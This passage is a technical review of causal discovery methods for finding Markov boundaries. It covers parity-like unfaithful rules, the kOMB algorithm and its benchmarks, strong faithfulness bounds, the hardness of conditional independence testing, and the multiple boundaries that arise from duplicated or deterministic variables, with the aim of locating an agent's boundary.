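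| Share of the time each switch is up | Correlation of the light with one switch | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 51% | 0.0003 | about 77 million |
| 55% | 0.008 | about 124,000 |
| 60% | 0.031 | about 8,000 |

The switches influence the light equally strongly in every row, but the rows differ in how much of that influence the analyst can see by looking at one switch at a time.

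An agent could easily follow a rule like this, because its response to a signal often depends on its internal state. Suppose an animal moves towards a smell when it is hungry and away from it when it is full, and is hungry half of the time. If the smell comes equally often from the left and the right, the direction the animal moves is independent of the smell's direction and independent of the animal's hunger, although the two together determine it. A one-at-a-time search for the boundary of the animal's movement would miss both variables.

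### Testing variables in pairs

The simplest repair is to let the search consider two variables together. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, work out when this is enough. They start from adjacency faithfulness, the part of faithfulness that requires any two variables joined by an arrow to be dependent whatever else the analyst conditions on. A light with two switches violates it. Their weaker assumption uses two definitions:

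- Two variables are 1-associated if they are dependent given every subset of the remaining variables, including the empty one.
- Three variables are 2-associated if any two of them are dependent given the third, and stay dependent when any subset of the remaining variables is added to the condition.

2-adjacency faithfulness is the assumption that any two variables joined by an arrow are either 1-associated or part of a 2-associated trio whose third member lies in the Markov boundary. The two-switch light satisfies this assumption because the light depends on X1 once X2 is known.

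The corresponding change to grow-shrink affects only the growing phase, which now also adds X to S if the target depends on X given S and some other variable Z.

With two switches, the search adds X1 because the light depends on X1 given X2. It then adds X2 using the ordinary single-variable test, since S already contains X1. The shrinking phase keeps both because it tests each switch given the other. Marx and colleagues prove that this search recovers the graphical boundary under the Markov condition, 2-adjacency faithfulness and an additional assumption about co-parents.

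Searching for these dependences requires many more tests. With 100 candidate variables, each round of growing goes from 100 tests to 10,000. Even if none of the candidates were related to the target, about 500 of those tests would pass a 95% confidence threshold by chance. The analyst therefore needs a stricter threshold, which makes weak but real dependences harder to detect.

Finding the trio also does not determine which way the arrows point. Marx and colleagues prove that a trio like the light and its two switches must contain a collider, but data on these three variables alone cannot identify which one it is. The data fit equally well with a graph in which the light and one switch jointly cause the position of the other switch.

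Another variable can sometimes settle the direction. Suppose the building has occasional power cuts, and W records whether the power is on. W is informative about the light but not about the switches. But if the analyst knows that the light is off and X2 is up, learning that the power is on suggests that X1 is up too, since two raised switches cancel. Only a graph in which the switches and the power all act on the light produces this pattern. An outside variable that acted on one of the switches instead would leave the direction undetermined, and an agent in that position could not tell its sensors from its effectors.

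The weaker assumption fails for the firm's advertising budgets, because spending by the head office and spending by the branch are independent given the total, while a 2-association requires them to be dependent. It also fails for the light with three switches, because the light is independent of any two of them.

### Testing larger sets

Lee and colleagues extend the idea to sets of any size. A dependence between two variables has order k if an analyst must condition on k other variables to expose it. An ordinary dependence has order 0. The dependence between a light and one of its switches has order 1 if there are two switches and order 2 if there are three. Under their k-order faithfulness assumption, roughly, whenever the graph connects two variables given a set S, conditioning on some group of at most k other variables exposes a dependence between them that no subset of S can remove.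 With k = 0, this is close to the usual faithfulness assumption.

Their algorithm, kOMB (for "k-order Markov blanket"), is a modified grow-shrink search with two settings. The number k limits the helpers, and the number l limits how many variables already in the candidate boundary the algorithm uses when it tries to explain a dependence away. For a target T it runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty candidate boundary S.
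2. Choose a variable X outside S and a group of at most k helpers, from inside or outside S. Test whether T is dependent on X given the helpers.
3. If it is, repeat the test with every set of up to l further members of S added to the condition. If any of these sets makes T and X independent, reject this choice and try another.
4. If the dependence survives, discard any helper that isn't needed, and add X and the remaining helpers to S together.
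5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing more can be added.
6. Shrink S by removing any member for which no group of helpers within S exposes a dependence on T that survives the checks in step 3.

With k set to 2, the algorithm solves the three-switch light on its sixth test. The first three tests detect no dependence between the light and any single switch, and the next two detect none between the light and X2 or X3 given X1. The sixth detects that the light depends on X3 given X1 and X2, so the algorithm adds all three switches at once.

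Step 3 keeps the conditioning sets small. Grow-shrink conditions on all of S, however large it has become, while kOMB never conditions on more than k + l variables. This limit requires another assumption, that a small set can always separate two variables that the graph separates. Lee and colleagues checked this on four standard test networks. The smallest separating sets averaged 2.2 variables or fewer in each network, but the largest of them in the Barley network contained nine.

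With n variables, N samples and a candidate boundary that never exceeds K members, the running time is at most proportional to

n^(k+1) × K^(k+l+1) × N.

Raising k by one therefore multiplies the worst case by about nK. In a search for agents in a simulation with 10,000 variables, using k = 2, there are about 500 billion ways to choose a candidate and two helpers. A computer running a million tests a second would need about six days for one pass over one target.

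There is also no way to know in advance how large k should be. A light with ten switches would require k = 9, and any smaller value would find nothing. Lee and colleagues leave the choice of k and l as an open problem, and suggest running the algorithm with several values and storing the test results for reuse.

kOMB was tested on five rules, each with three fair coins as inputs and an output that follows the rule 90% of the time. Each rule had ten samples of 100 observations, and each sample was searched for the boundary of each of the four variables, for 40 searches per rule. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of returned variables that belong in the boundary) with recall (the share of boundary members that the search returned). A score of 1 is perfect.

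| Rule for the output | Grow-shrink | kOMB, k = 1 | kOMB, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd number of ones (parity) | 0.025 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| exactly one | 0.313 | 0.675 | 1.000 |
| exactly two | 0.288 | 0.675 | 1.000 |
| at least one ("or") | 0.365 | 0.560 | 0.710 |
| all three ("and") | 0.410 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The parity results match the theory. The grow-shrink score of 0.025 would result if two of the 40 searches picked up a single variable by chance and the rest returned nothing. Using k = 1 hardly helps, because no pair of coins carries any information.

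### Faithful rules in small samples

The other four rules in the table are faithful, so grow-shrink would recover their boundaries with unlimited data. Its low scores come from having only 100 observations. For the "exactly one" rule, Lee and colleagues also report recall at two sample sizes:

| Method | Recall, 100 observations | Recall, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Grow-shrink | 28% | 100% |
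| kOMB, k = 1 | 78% | 100% |
| kOMB, k = 2 | 100% | 100% |

It may seem odd that a test with more conditioning variables should need less data, given that conditioning divides the sample into smaller groups. The explanation lies in how the output responds to X1 when the other two coins are known:

| Other two coins | Output is 1 if X1 = 1 | Output is 1 if X1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 90% | 10% |
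| one of them 1 | 10% | 90% |
| both 1 | 10% | 10% |

X1 raises the probability of the output in the first row and lowers it in the second. A test that ignores the other coins averages over the rows, so the opposite effects mostly cancel. The remaining difference, 30% versus 50%, corresponds to a correlation of −0.20. At the 1% significance level that Lee and colleagues used, a single test would detect a correlation of that size only about 30% of the time with 100 observations, but almost always with 1,000.

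Conditioning on the other two coins removes the cancellation. The squared correlation rises from 0.04 to an average of 0.48 across the four groups, which more than makes up for splitting the data. For the "and" and "or" rules, in which X1 always pushes the output in the same direction, it rises only from 0.06 to 0.16, consistent with the smaller improvement in their scores.

This makes parity less of a special case than it appears from the measure-zero theorem. A one-at-a-time search on a small sample can miss a rule that is only partly like parity, with effects that change sign depending on other variables.

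### Results on more realistic networks

Lee and colleagues also ran kOMB on four networks that researchers commonly use as benchmarks, with 27 to 48 variables each. They drew samples of 5,000 observations and searched for the boundaries of the ten variables with the most neighbours. In their main comparison, k and l increase together. Going from 1 to 2 raised the score on Alarm and Insurance, and lowered it on Barley and Mildew. Their appendix also varies the two settings separately:

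| Method | Alarm | Insurance | Barley | Mildew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow-shrink | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| kOMB, k = 1, l = 1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| kOMB, k = 2, l = 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| kOMB, k = 1, l = 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| kOMB, k = 2, l = 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The last two rows are the same to two decimal places, so allowing a second helper makes no difference once l is 2. The improvement on Alarm and the decline on Barley therefore both come from raising l. With l = 1, raising k barely changes the scores on Alarm and Insurance and lowers them on the other two. The scores also vary between target variables, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.20, so a gain from 0.78 to 0.82 is weak evidence of a real improvement. Lee and colleagues conclude that exploring relationships among four variables at a time has merit. Their synthetic examples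 support this, but I don't think their benchmarks do. On the benchmarks, kOMB does much better than grow-shrink even with k = 1.

Barley and Mildew suffer because many of their variables can take a large number of values. A test of X against Y has to estimate how often each combination of values occurs, and the number of combinations multiplies with every variable in the condition. With 5,000 observations, the average number per combination falls quickly:

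| Values per variable | Conditioning on 2 variables | Conditioning on 4 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 312 | 78 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Lee and colleagues consider their standard test too weak when the average is below five, and switch to one designed for sparse data. Even so, a test with too little data usually fails to reject independence, and kOMB then treats the dependence as explained away. A true member of the boundary must pass every check in step 3 to stay in, and raising l adds checks with larger conditioning sets.

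An analyst therefore has to choose between small conditioning sets, which miss dependences like parity, and large ones, which miss ordinary dependences when the sample is small. The best size depends on how many values the variables have and on which kinds of rule the system contains, and the analyst usually doesn't know the rules.

The larger searches are also slow. On Barley, grow-shrink took less than two seconds, while kOMB took about a minute with both settings at 1 and five and a half minutes with both at 2. With k = 3, kOMB did not finish within the half hour allowed.

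### How much of the parameter space is nearly unfaithful

The tables for the switches and the coins each describe one system. Uhler and colleagues ask how often a randomly chosen system has a dependence too weak to detect. They use λ-strong faithfulness, a condition Zhang and Spirtes introduced for normally distributed variables. It requires that whenever the graph does not separate two variables given a set S, their partial correlation given S is larger than λ in absolute value. Plain faithfulness requires only that this correlation isn't zero.

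The stronger condition is useful because plain faithfulness gives a weak guarantee. For any one faithful system, a search based on independence tests makes fewer errors as the data grow. But no sample size is large enough for every faithful system, because there is always another one that is closer to a violation and needs more data. For example, switches that are up 51% of the time need far more data than switches that are up 55% of the time. A procedure whose guarantee covers all the systems at once is called uniformly consistent. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* argues that something like strong faithfulness is close to necessary for such a guarantee, unless the analyst has substantial background knowledge.

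Uhler and colleagues assume that each arrow's strength is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and derive lower bounds on the share of systems that violate the condition. For a tree, in which every variable except the root has exactly one parent, the argument is simple. A system violates the condition if any arrow has a strength below λ in absolute value. Each arrow escapes this with probability 1 − λ, and a tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows, so the share of violations is at least

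1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1).

Other graphs have many more ways to go wrong, because separate paths between two variables can nearly cancel. Putting λ = 0.01 into their formulas gives these minimum shares:

| Graph | 10 variables | 20 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9% | 17% | 39% |
| Single ring of links | 37% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| One cause acting on one effect through parallel intermediaries | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

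Following the arrows around the ring never leads back to the starting point, so the graph is still acyclic. Setting λ to 0.01 is also generous to the analyst, since detecting a correlation that small takes about 78,000 independent observations.

These figures overstate the risk for someone who wants only one variable's boundary, because strong faithfulness covers every pair of variables and every conditioning set, while a search for one target runs only some of those tests. When Uhler and colleagues count only pairs joined by an arrow, the lower bound for a ring of ten variables falls from 37% to 17%, though the bound for parallel intermediaries stays the same. The bounds also depend on the assumed arrow strengths and would be smaller if the arrows were stronger.

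They also point out that the problem largely disappears if the analyst knows the causal order of the variables beforehand. With three variables, the analyst would then only have to check whether each of the three arrows has a strength of zero, and would never need the tests in which paths can cancel. Recordings over time sometimes provide such an order, but snapshots don't.

More recent work suggests that the difficulty also arises with nonlinear relationships. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) finds that, in random graphs with nonlinear functions, the proportion of strongly faithful systems again drops rapidly as the graphs become larger and denser. It also finds that this limits both the accuracy of causal discovery methods based on neural networks and how quickly they improve with more data.

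### Methods that depend on different assumptions

Different searches use different tests, so a violation that misleads one may not affect another. Gupta, Childers and Lipton (2023), in *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects*, exploit this difference in working out which neighbours of a target X are its parents. Existing methods map the neighbourhood of X, then the neighbourhoods of its neighbours, and continue until they can orient the links around X. Gupta and colleagues instead look for two other variables that are independent until the test also conditions on X. X must then be a collider between them or a descendant of such a collider, and the neighbours of X that separate it from those variables must be its parents.

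Gupta and colleagues prove that combining the two approaches requires strictly weaker assumptions than relying on one of them. If the analyst assumes only that one of the two is right, without knowing which, the combination still gives a cautious range for the effect of X on an outcome. This could help sort an agent's sensors from its effectors, but it doesn't solve the parity problem. The new method starts by estimating the Markov boundary of X, and their experiments do this with an existing one-at-a-time search called IAMB. Lee and colleagues tried IAMB and seven other searches on their synthetic rules, and none of the eight did better than grow-shrink.

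Another option, differentiable causal discovery, avoids independence tests. It treats the strengths of all the possible arrows as adjustable numbers and looks for the values that best fit the data, with a penalty that pushes the graph towards having no loops. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve algorithms of various kinds on more than 2,400 synthetic datasets, under eight violations of the usual assumptions, including unfaithfulness. The differentiable methods performed well in most of these scenarios.

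The exception came when Yi and colleagues rescaled every variable to have the same variance. Sensitivity to scale is a serious weakness when drawing boundaries from measurements, because the choice of units is arbitrary and shouldn't affect which variables belong to an agent. These methods also replace faithfulness with assumptions about the form of the relationships, and a method that assumes linear relationships can't represent a parity rule.

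### Why no test works for all continuous data

When the conditioning variables are continuous, as temperatures, voltages and positions are, conditional independence tests also have a limit that more data doesn't remove. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove a result that holds for any sample size and any false alarm rate, say 5%. If a test keeps to that rate on every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it detects dependence at most 5% of the time on every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z. Reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would do just as well.

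The reason is that no two observations share exactly the same value of a continuous Z. With a yes-or-no Z, an analyst can test X against Y separately in each group, and the theorem doesn't apply. With a continuous Z, the analyst has to compare observations whose values of Z are merely close, and assume that X and Y behave similarly at nearby values. Without that assumption, an apparent dependence always has another possible explanation, which is that the distant decimal places of Z determine both X and Y. X and Y would then be independent given the exact value of Z, yet look dependent in any sample.

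The theorem surprised people partly because testing ordinary independence, with no Z, has no such limit. An analyst can shuffle the values of Y at random, see how strong a relationship arises by chance, and compare it with the observed one. Shah and Peters also show that valid tests can't detect even some dependent distributions that are a fixed distance away from every conditionally independent one.

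A usable test therefore has to assume something about the system. Partial correlation assumes normal distributions, for example. Shah and Peters propose a test with a weaker requirement, the generalised covariance measure:

1. Predict X from Z, using any regression method, and record the errors.
2. Predict Y from Z in the same way.
3. Multiply the two errors for each observation, and average the products.
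4. Report a dependence if the average is too far from zero, given how much the products vary.

If X and Y are independent given Z, errors in predicting X from Z should be uncorrelated with errors in predicting Y from Z. A test for this correlation is valid as long as the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. The test therefore relies on an assumption about regression accuracy, which analysts can judge more easily than an assumption about the whole distribution.

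Testing only the average product of the errors also avoids one kind of false positive. Suppose Z controls how widely X and Y vary, but nothing else connects them. The errors will then tend to be large at the same time, so a test for any kind of relationship between them would wrongly report that X and Y are dependent given Z. Their average product is still zero, so the generalised covariance measure doesn't report a dependence.

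The same feature makes the generalised covariance measure miss parity rules. In the light with three switches, the product of the errors for X1 and Y is positive on average in half of the groups and negative in the other half, so the overall average is zero even though the test conditions on the right variables. Marx and colleagues describe a continuous version, in which X and Z are normally distributed and the sign of Y is the sign of X times Z. The measure would miss this dependence for the same reason. Marx and colleagues report that kernel-based tests, which can detect more general patterns, reliably find a dependence among the three variables jointly. But a more sensitive test needs stronger assumptions to control false alarms, and the analyst has to justify them from knowledge of the system.

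Conditional independence becomes testable when the analyst knows the distribution of X given Z. Analysts rarely know this distribution for passive recordings, but an experimenter who sets X at random knows it because they chose it.

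## Duplicated sensors: deterministic relations and boundaries that are not unique

### One reading recorded twice

Even with unlimited data and error-free tests, a search can return the wrong variables, because the target may have more than one Markov boundary. Suppose a fire alarm, T, responds only to a smoke sensor's reading, S, apart from an occasional misfire. A lobby panel shows an exact copy of the reading, S′. The arrows run T ← S → S′, so the graphical boundary of T is {S}.

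In the distribution, however, the sensor and the panel are interchangeable:

T ⊥ S′ | S and T ⊥ S | S′.

Someone who knows the sensor's reading S learns nothing more about the alarm T from the panel S′, because S blocks the only path between S′ and T. Someone who sees the panel likewise learns nothing more about the alarm from the sensor, because the panel already shows S. {S} and {S′} are therefore both Markov boundaries of T.

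The intersection property fails here. It would combine T ⊥ S | S′ and T ⊥ S′ | S into T ⊥ {S, S′}, which would mean that the alarm is unrelated to smoke. Total conditioning makes the same mistake. It tests T against S given S′ by comparing cases with the same panel reading, but S never varies among those cases, so the test can't detect any dependence. The test of T against S′ given S fails in the same way, so the method returns the empty set.

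With partial correlations, the calculation breaks down altogether. If the alarm has a correlation of r with each reading, and the two readings have a correlation of 1 with each other, the formula gives

(r − r · 1) / √((1 − r²)(1 − 1²)) = 0/0.

A program will then report either an error or a meaningless number produced by rounding.

Grow-shrink search does better because it adds whichever reading it tests first, which makes the other redundant. The result is a Markov boundary, but whether it contains the sensor or the panel may depend on the order of the columns in the data file. The two readings carry exactly the same information about the target, so ranking the variables by that information beforehand, as *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection* describes, doesn't settle which comes first.

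### Ten sensors and 1,024 boundaries

Suppose the alarm responds to ten independent smoke sensors, each with a copy on the panel. Any set that contains either the sensor or its copy for each of the ten screens the alarm off, because it fixes all ten readings. No member of such a set can be dropped, because the other nine readings are independent of the missing one. With two choices for each sensor, the alarm has 2^10 = 1,024 Markov boundaries, and only one of them is the graphical boundary.

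Total conditioning again returns the empty set. Grow-shrink returns one of the 1,024 boundaries. If it were equally likely to meet each sensor or its copy first, it would return five sensors and five copies on average. If only three of the ten sensors had copies, there would be eight boundaries, and total conditioning would return the seven sensors without copies.

A target can also have several Markov boundaries when no variable is an exact function of another. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) describes a network of three genes, A, B and C, and a disease, T. Neither A nor B determines the other, but {A, C} and {B, C} are both Markov boundaries of T, and collecting more data does not remove the ambiguity.

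Suppose two smoke sensors each report "clear", "hazy" or "dense", and they always agree about whether the smoke is dense but often disagree about whether the air is clear or hazy. If the alarm responds only to dense smoke, either sensor screens off the alarm from the other sensor. In Boege's diagram, which joins values that can occur together, "dense" forms one connected piece, and "clear" and "hazy" form another.

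In the gene network, A is a cause of the disease and B is not. Statnikov and Aliferis warn that an algorithm returning only {B, C} would miss A and direct researchers towards B.

### Finding all the boundaries

Statnikov and Aliferis work on molecular signatures, which are sets of measurements, usually of gene activity, that predict a disease or its outcome. Different analyses of the same data often produce different signatures that predict equally well. Statnikov and Aliferis prove that the signatures with the best possible predictions and no redundant genes are exactly the Markov boundaries of the disease, and they present an algorithm, TIE*, that lists them all:

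1. Find one boundary M using an ordinary search.
2. Remove some of the variables from the data, beginning with members of boundaries already found, and search again.
3. If the new set predicts the target as well as M does, record it as another boundary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to remove.

For the single smoke sensor, the algorithm might find {S}, remove S and find {S′}. With both removed, nothing predicts the alarm, so it stops. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* explains that TIE* saves time by not trying to remove a set of variables together with others if removing that set alone leaves no boundary. But it still needs at least one search per boundary, so the ten sensors would require more than a thousand searches. Statnikov and Aliferis show that the number of boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

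In a simulated system with 72 boundaries, TIE* found all of them, both with 30 variables and with 1,000. A simpler method, which removes the variables in each boundary it finds before searching again, found only one, because every other boundary shared a variable with it.

Statnikov and Aliferis also generated data that closely imitated real gene measurements, with up to 30,000 samples. The number of sets that TIE* returned fell at first as the sample grew. From 4,500 samples on, it stayed between 160 and 644, or between 53 and 279 not counting sets that contained another. This suggests that small samples cause only some of the ambiguity.

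For real data, they used six pairs of cancer datasets. They found signatures in one dataset of each pair and tested them on the other, which came from a different laboratory or was measured with a different technology. TIE* signatures matched the best average performance in five of the six pairs, while none of the eight competing methods did so in more than two. A 2013 paper by Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues extended the comparison to 26 algorithms and variants on 15 datasets.

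A signature that predicts well on new patients is useful, but it may not be a boundary. Step 3 requires judging whether two sets predict equally well, and in a small sample a slightly worse set can pass. Statnikov and Aliferis acknowledge this and list nine possible causes of multiple signatures. One is duplicated sensors, since the chips that measure gene activity often carry several probes for the same gene.

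A full list of boundaries can still narrow down the causes. *Causal graph-based analysis of genome-wide association data in rheumatoid arthritis* applies TIE* to genetic variants. Under four standard assumptions, each variant in the boundaries it finds either belongs to the disease's graphical boundary or is statistically equivalent to one that does. The list doesn't show which variants are only equivalent.

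### A variable computed from another

A variable that is a function of another can cause trouble even if it isn't a copy, and such variables are common in real data. Body mass index is computed from weight and height. In survival studies, as *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) notes, a patient's observed survival is a function of the true survival time and the time at which observation ended.

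Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, give the simplest example, a chain X → Y → Z in which Y = f(X) exactly, while Z also contains noise. They consider what happens when an analyst runs the PC algorithm, a standard method for recovering causal graphs. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link as soon as it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent:

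| Pair | Independent given | Reason | PC's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | nothing | X determines Y | keeps the link |
| X and Z | Y | Y blocks the path | deletes the link, correctly |
| Y and Z | X | X fixes Y, so Y can't vary | deletes a true link |

PC therefore leaves Z unconnected, although Z is correlated with both X and Y.

Determinism also affects boundary searches. {X} and {Y} are each a boundary of Z, even if f loses information, as when Y records only whether X is above a threshold. Total conditioning with Z as the target returns the empty set. If the target is Y, its graphical boundary is {X, Z}, but its statistical boundary is just {X}, because X determines Y and no other variable can add information about it.

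If X is an animal's sensory state, Y its internal state and Z its action, a search for Y's Markov blanket would find the sensor and miss the effector. The more exactly an agent's sensory state determines its internal state, the harder it is to detect its effectors.

Li and colleagues also tested PC on 3,000 United States census records with five variables, which were age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income. Adjusted income is annual income multiplied by a constant, so the two variables contain the same information. PC linked the two incomes to each other and to nothing else, which would mean that a person's income is unrelated to their age, sex or occupation.

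### D-separation

The ordinary d-separation rule doesn't predict these extra independences, because it uses only the arrows. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended it to graphs in which some variables are exact functions of their parents, and called the extended rule D-separation, with a capital D. A set S determines its own members, along with any variable that is an exact function of its parents when S determines all of those parents. D-separation keeps the ordinary rule with one change, which is that a non-collider on a path, including either endpoint, blocks the path if S determines it, even if S doesn't contain it.

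In the chain, X determines Y, so conditioning on X blocks the path Y → Z even though no variable lies between Y and Z. Therefore, D-separation correctly predicts that Y and Z are independent given X.

This rule traces determination only from causes to effects, so it would not show that the panel reading fixes the sensor reading, which is true only because the copying can be undone. The philosopher Clark Glymour, whose work Li and colleagues build on, gives a more general account, in which determinism violates faithfulness in only two ways. Either the conditioning set S fixes one of the two variables under test, as in the chain, or S fixes some other set that separates them in the graph. For example, if a sensor drives both an alarm and a sprinkler, conditioning on the panel reading fixes the sensor reading and so makes the alarm and the sprinkler independent, although the panel is not on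 the path between them.

D-separation is useful to someone who already has the graph and knows which variables are functions of others. The same is true of the methods that *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* recommends for deterministic variables, such as an algorithm by Shachter (1988) that removes them from some graphs without losing information. An analyst who starts from data must first detect the deterministic relations.

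*Factored space models* (2024) represents every quantity as a function of independent background factors, so it doesn't need to distinguish variables in the graph from variables computed from them. It defines independence for all such functions. For instance, two quantities that depend on entirely different factors are independent. This could suit a search for agents, whose candidate parts are often computed from finer measurements, such as an object's position computed from the pixels of an image.

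### Recovering the graph when some variables determine others

In 2012 Jan Lemeire and co-authors published a conservative variant of PC that runs additional independence tests and, when they conflict, marks a link as doubtful instead of deleting it. Glymour's variant restricts which variables the tests may condition on. Li and colleagues point out that none of these methods comes with a proof that it recovers the right graph.

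Li and colleagues use a different principle. Instead of deleting links one test at a time, their method gives each possible graph a score that rewards it for fitting the data and penalises it for each link. A graph that left income unconnected would score badly, because it couldn't explain why income varies with age. They assume that the true graph has fewer links than any rival that satisfies the Markov condition, apart from rivals that imply exactly the same independences. Their algorithm, DGES, has three phases:

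1. Find the smallest groups of variables in which some members determine another.
2. Build a graph by adding and removing links one at a time according to the score, ignoring any independence that arises because the conditioning variables determine one of the pair.
3. Search exhaustively among the variables in those groups and their neighbours, to remove unnecessary links.

This works, for example, if a disease depends only on body mass index (BMI). Then {BMI} and {weight, height} are both Markov boundaries of the disease, but the graph that links the disease to BMI has one link fewer, so the method correctly chooses it. If weight and height each affect the disease directly, any two of the three measurements screen it off equally well. The three corresponding graphs have the same number of links, so the score can't distinguish them.

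Li and colleagues' theorem sets the same limit. It requires a variable to have fewer direct causes within a group than the group's size minus one. A group of three can therefore contain at most one direct cause. A pair of exact copies can contain none, so the theorem never covers a variable that responds to a duplicated sensor.

The experiments reflect this limit. In the simulations, every deterministic group had at least three variables, and Li and colleagues scored only the links between those groups and the remaining variables. DGES and an exhaustive search generally did better than Glymour's method and an ordinary score-based search, but the exhaustive search became much slower as variables were added. On 4,194 records from drug trials, DGES correctly grouped height, weight and BMI together, and a drug's elimination rate with its half-life.

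On the census data, DGES connected income to the other variables, an improvement on PC. But it linked occupation to the ordinary income figure, and age and sex to the adjusted one. The data cannot justify this division, because each figure is a fixed multiple of the other.

### Labels that determine what they label

Analysts sometimes introduce exact relations themselves. When they combine recordings of several animals, they often add a column identifying the animal, which determines everything that stays constant for each animal, such as its species or sex. A test of whether species affects behaviour, given the animal's identity, will then always indicate independence.

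Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, address this problem for river flow measured in different catchments. A catchment's label determines its altitude and vegetation, so including the label accounts for local conditions that nobody recorded, but it also makes the recorded conditions redundant. Their algorithm therefore first tests whether recorded conditions such as altitude affect the flow, without using the label. It then tests whether the flow still depends on the label, given the conditions found to affect it. If it does, some unrecorded feature of the catchments is affecting the flow.

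The second test is informative only if the recorded conditions don't identify the catchment. If every catchment had a different altitude, altitude would determine the label, so the label could never add information. Günther and colleagues assume that the recorded conditions don't determine the label.

### Near-copies

Two separate sensors side by side never agree exactly, and a small difference between them is enough to make the boundary unique in theory. Suppose S is normally distributed with variance 1, T = S + noise with variance 1, and a second sensor records S′ = S + error. The intersection property holds, and the only Markov boundary of T is {S}. But to find it, an analyst must detect that T depends on S given S′, and this partial correlation is σ/√(1 + 2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error:

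| σ | Correlation of S and S′ | Partial correlation of T and S given S′ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.28 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | about 800 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | about 79,000 |

The last column uses the same formula as the calculations for Kennaway's controller. With smaller samples, total conditioning will usually return the empty set, as it does for exact copies, even though each sensor alone has a correlation of about 0.7 with the target. If grow-shrink tests S′ first, it will usually return {S′}.

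Near-copies are normal in data recorded on a grid, such as a weather map or an image, because neighbouring points have almost the same value. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to test whether sea temperatures across the Pacific influence air pressure across the Atlantic. Treating every grid point as a separate variable requires very many tests, and the resulting graph depends strongly on the grid's resolution. Ninad and colleagues also doubt that a single grid point can be a cause in its own right, since phenomena like El Niño arise from the whole region.

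Many researchers average the grid points instead, but an average can hide the relationship. If only a secondary pattern in the Pacific influences the Atlantic, a summary that keeps just the dominant pattern will miss that influence. Ninad and colleagues propose testing each whole group of points as one variable. Near-copies then no longer make each other look redundant, because the test doesn't measure what one point adds to its neighbours. However, tests on large groups are difficult. Ninad and colleagues also propose ways to check how well a summary preserves the independences in the full data.

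Grouping requires knowing which points belong together. Climate scientists can draw a box around the tropical Pacific, but a search for agents can't begin this way because its purpose is to decide which variables belong together.

### Systems with no randomness

A computer simulation that uses no random numbers is an extreme case of determinism. Its complete state at one step fixes every later state, so only its starting state can be uncertain. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours.

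Suppose the starting grid is random and the target is one cell at the next step. Nine cells of the starting grid determine the target exactly, so they form a Markov boundary. The graphical boundary has 42 cells, because it also includes the nine cells that the target influences one step later and the 24 other cells that influence those nine. As in the chain, the data give a boundary that contains the target's causes but none of its effects.

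Conditioning on the grid's complete state makes the problem worse. Because the grid is deterministic, its complete state at one time fixes every later variable, and variables with fixed values are independent of one another. If a researcher divides the grid into an inside and an outside and tests whether they evolve independently given the complete earlier state, every division passes, so the test can't pick out an agent.

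A less extreme case is a system whose behaviour follows exact laws but whose measurements contain noise. Konkathi and Tangirala (2025), in *Causal discovery in deterministic discrete LTI-DAE systems*, study linear systems of this kind, in which feedback control or a conservation law ties some variables together at every moment. To find the driver variables, which determine the others, their method first estimates how many exact relations hold at a single moment and how many connect one moment with the next. It then looks for ways to split the variables into drivers and non-drivers consistent with those relations.

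They report that the method identifies the drivers only up to a minimal subset. A pipe that splits in two shows why there may be no unique answer. The flow in equals the sum of the two flows out, so any two of the flows determine the third. We can't tell from the equation which two come first. Kennaway's identity P = O + D has the same form.

Researchers usually avoid complete determinism by measuring only part of a system or by rounding the measurements, so that the details they leave out act as noise. The boundary they find then depends partly on which details they left out.

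### Which boundary belongs to the agent?

All the Markov boundaries of a target have something in common. If M1 and M2 are both blankets of T, then

P(T | M1) = P(T | all the other variables) = P(T | M2).

The 1,024 boundaries always give the same prediction of T and differ only in which variables they contain. For forecasting the alarm, the best choice is therefore the one that is cheapest to measure.

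The differences matter to someone who wants to know where an agent ends. {S} puts the edge of the fire alarm at the sensor on the ceiling, while {S′} puts it at a panel in the lobby that has no effect on the alarm. Many animals' nervous systems make copies of the commands they send to the muscles. If such a copy were exact, a search could place the edge of the animal at the copy, inside its brain, instead of at the muscles.

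Combining the boundaries doesn't solve the problem. Their intersection may be empty, and their union would include every sensor and every copy.

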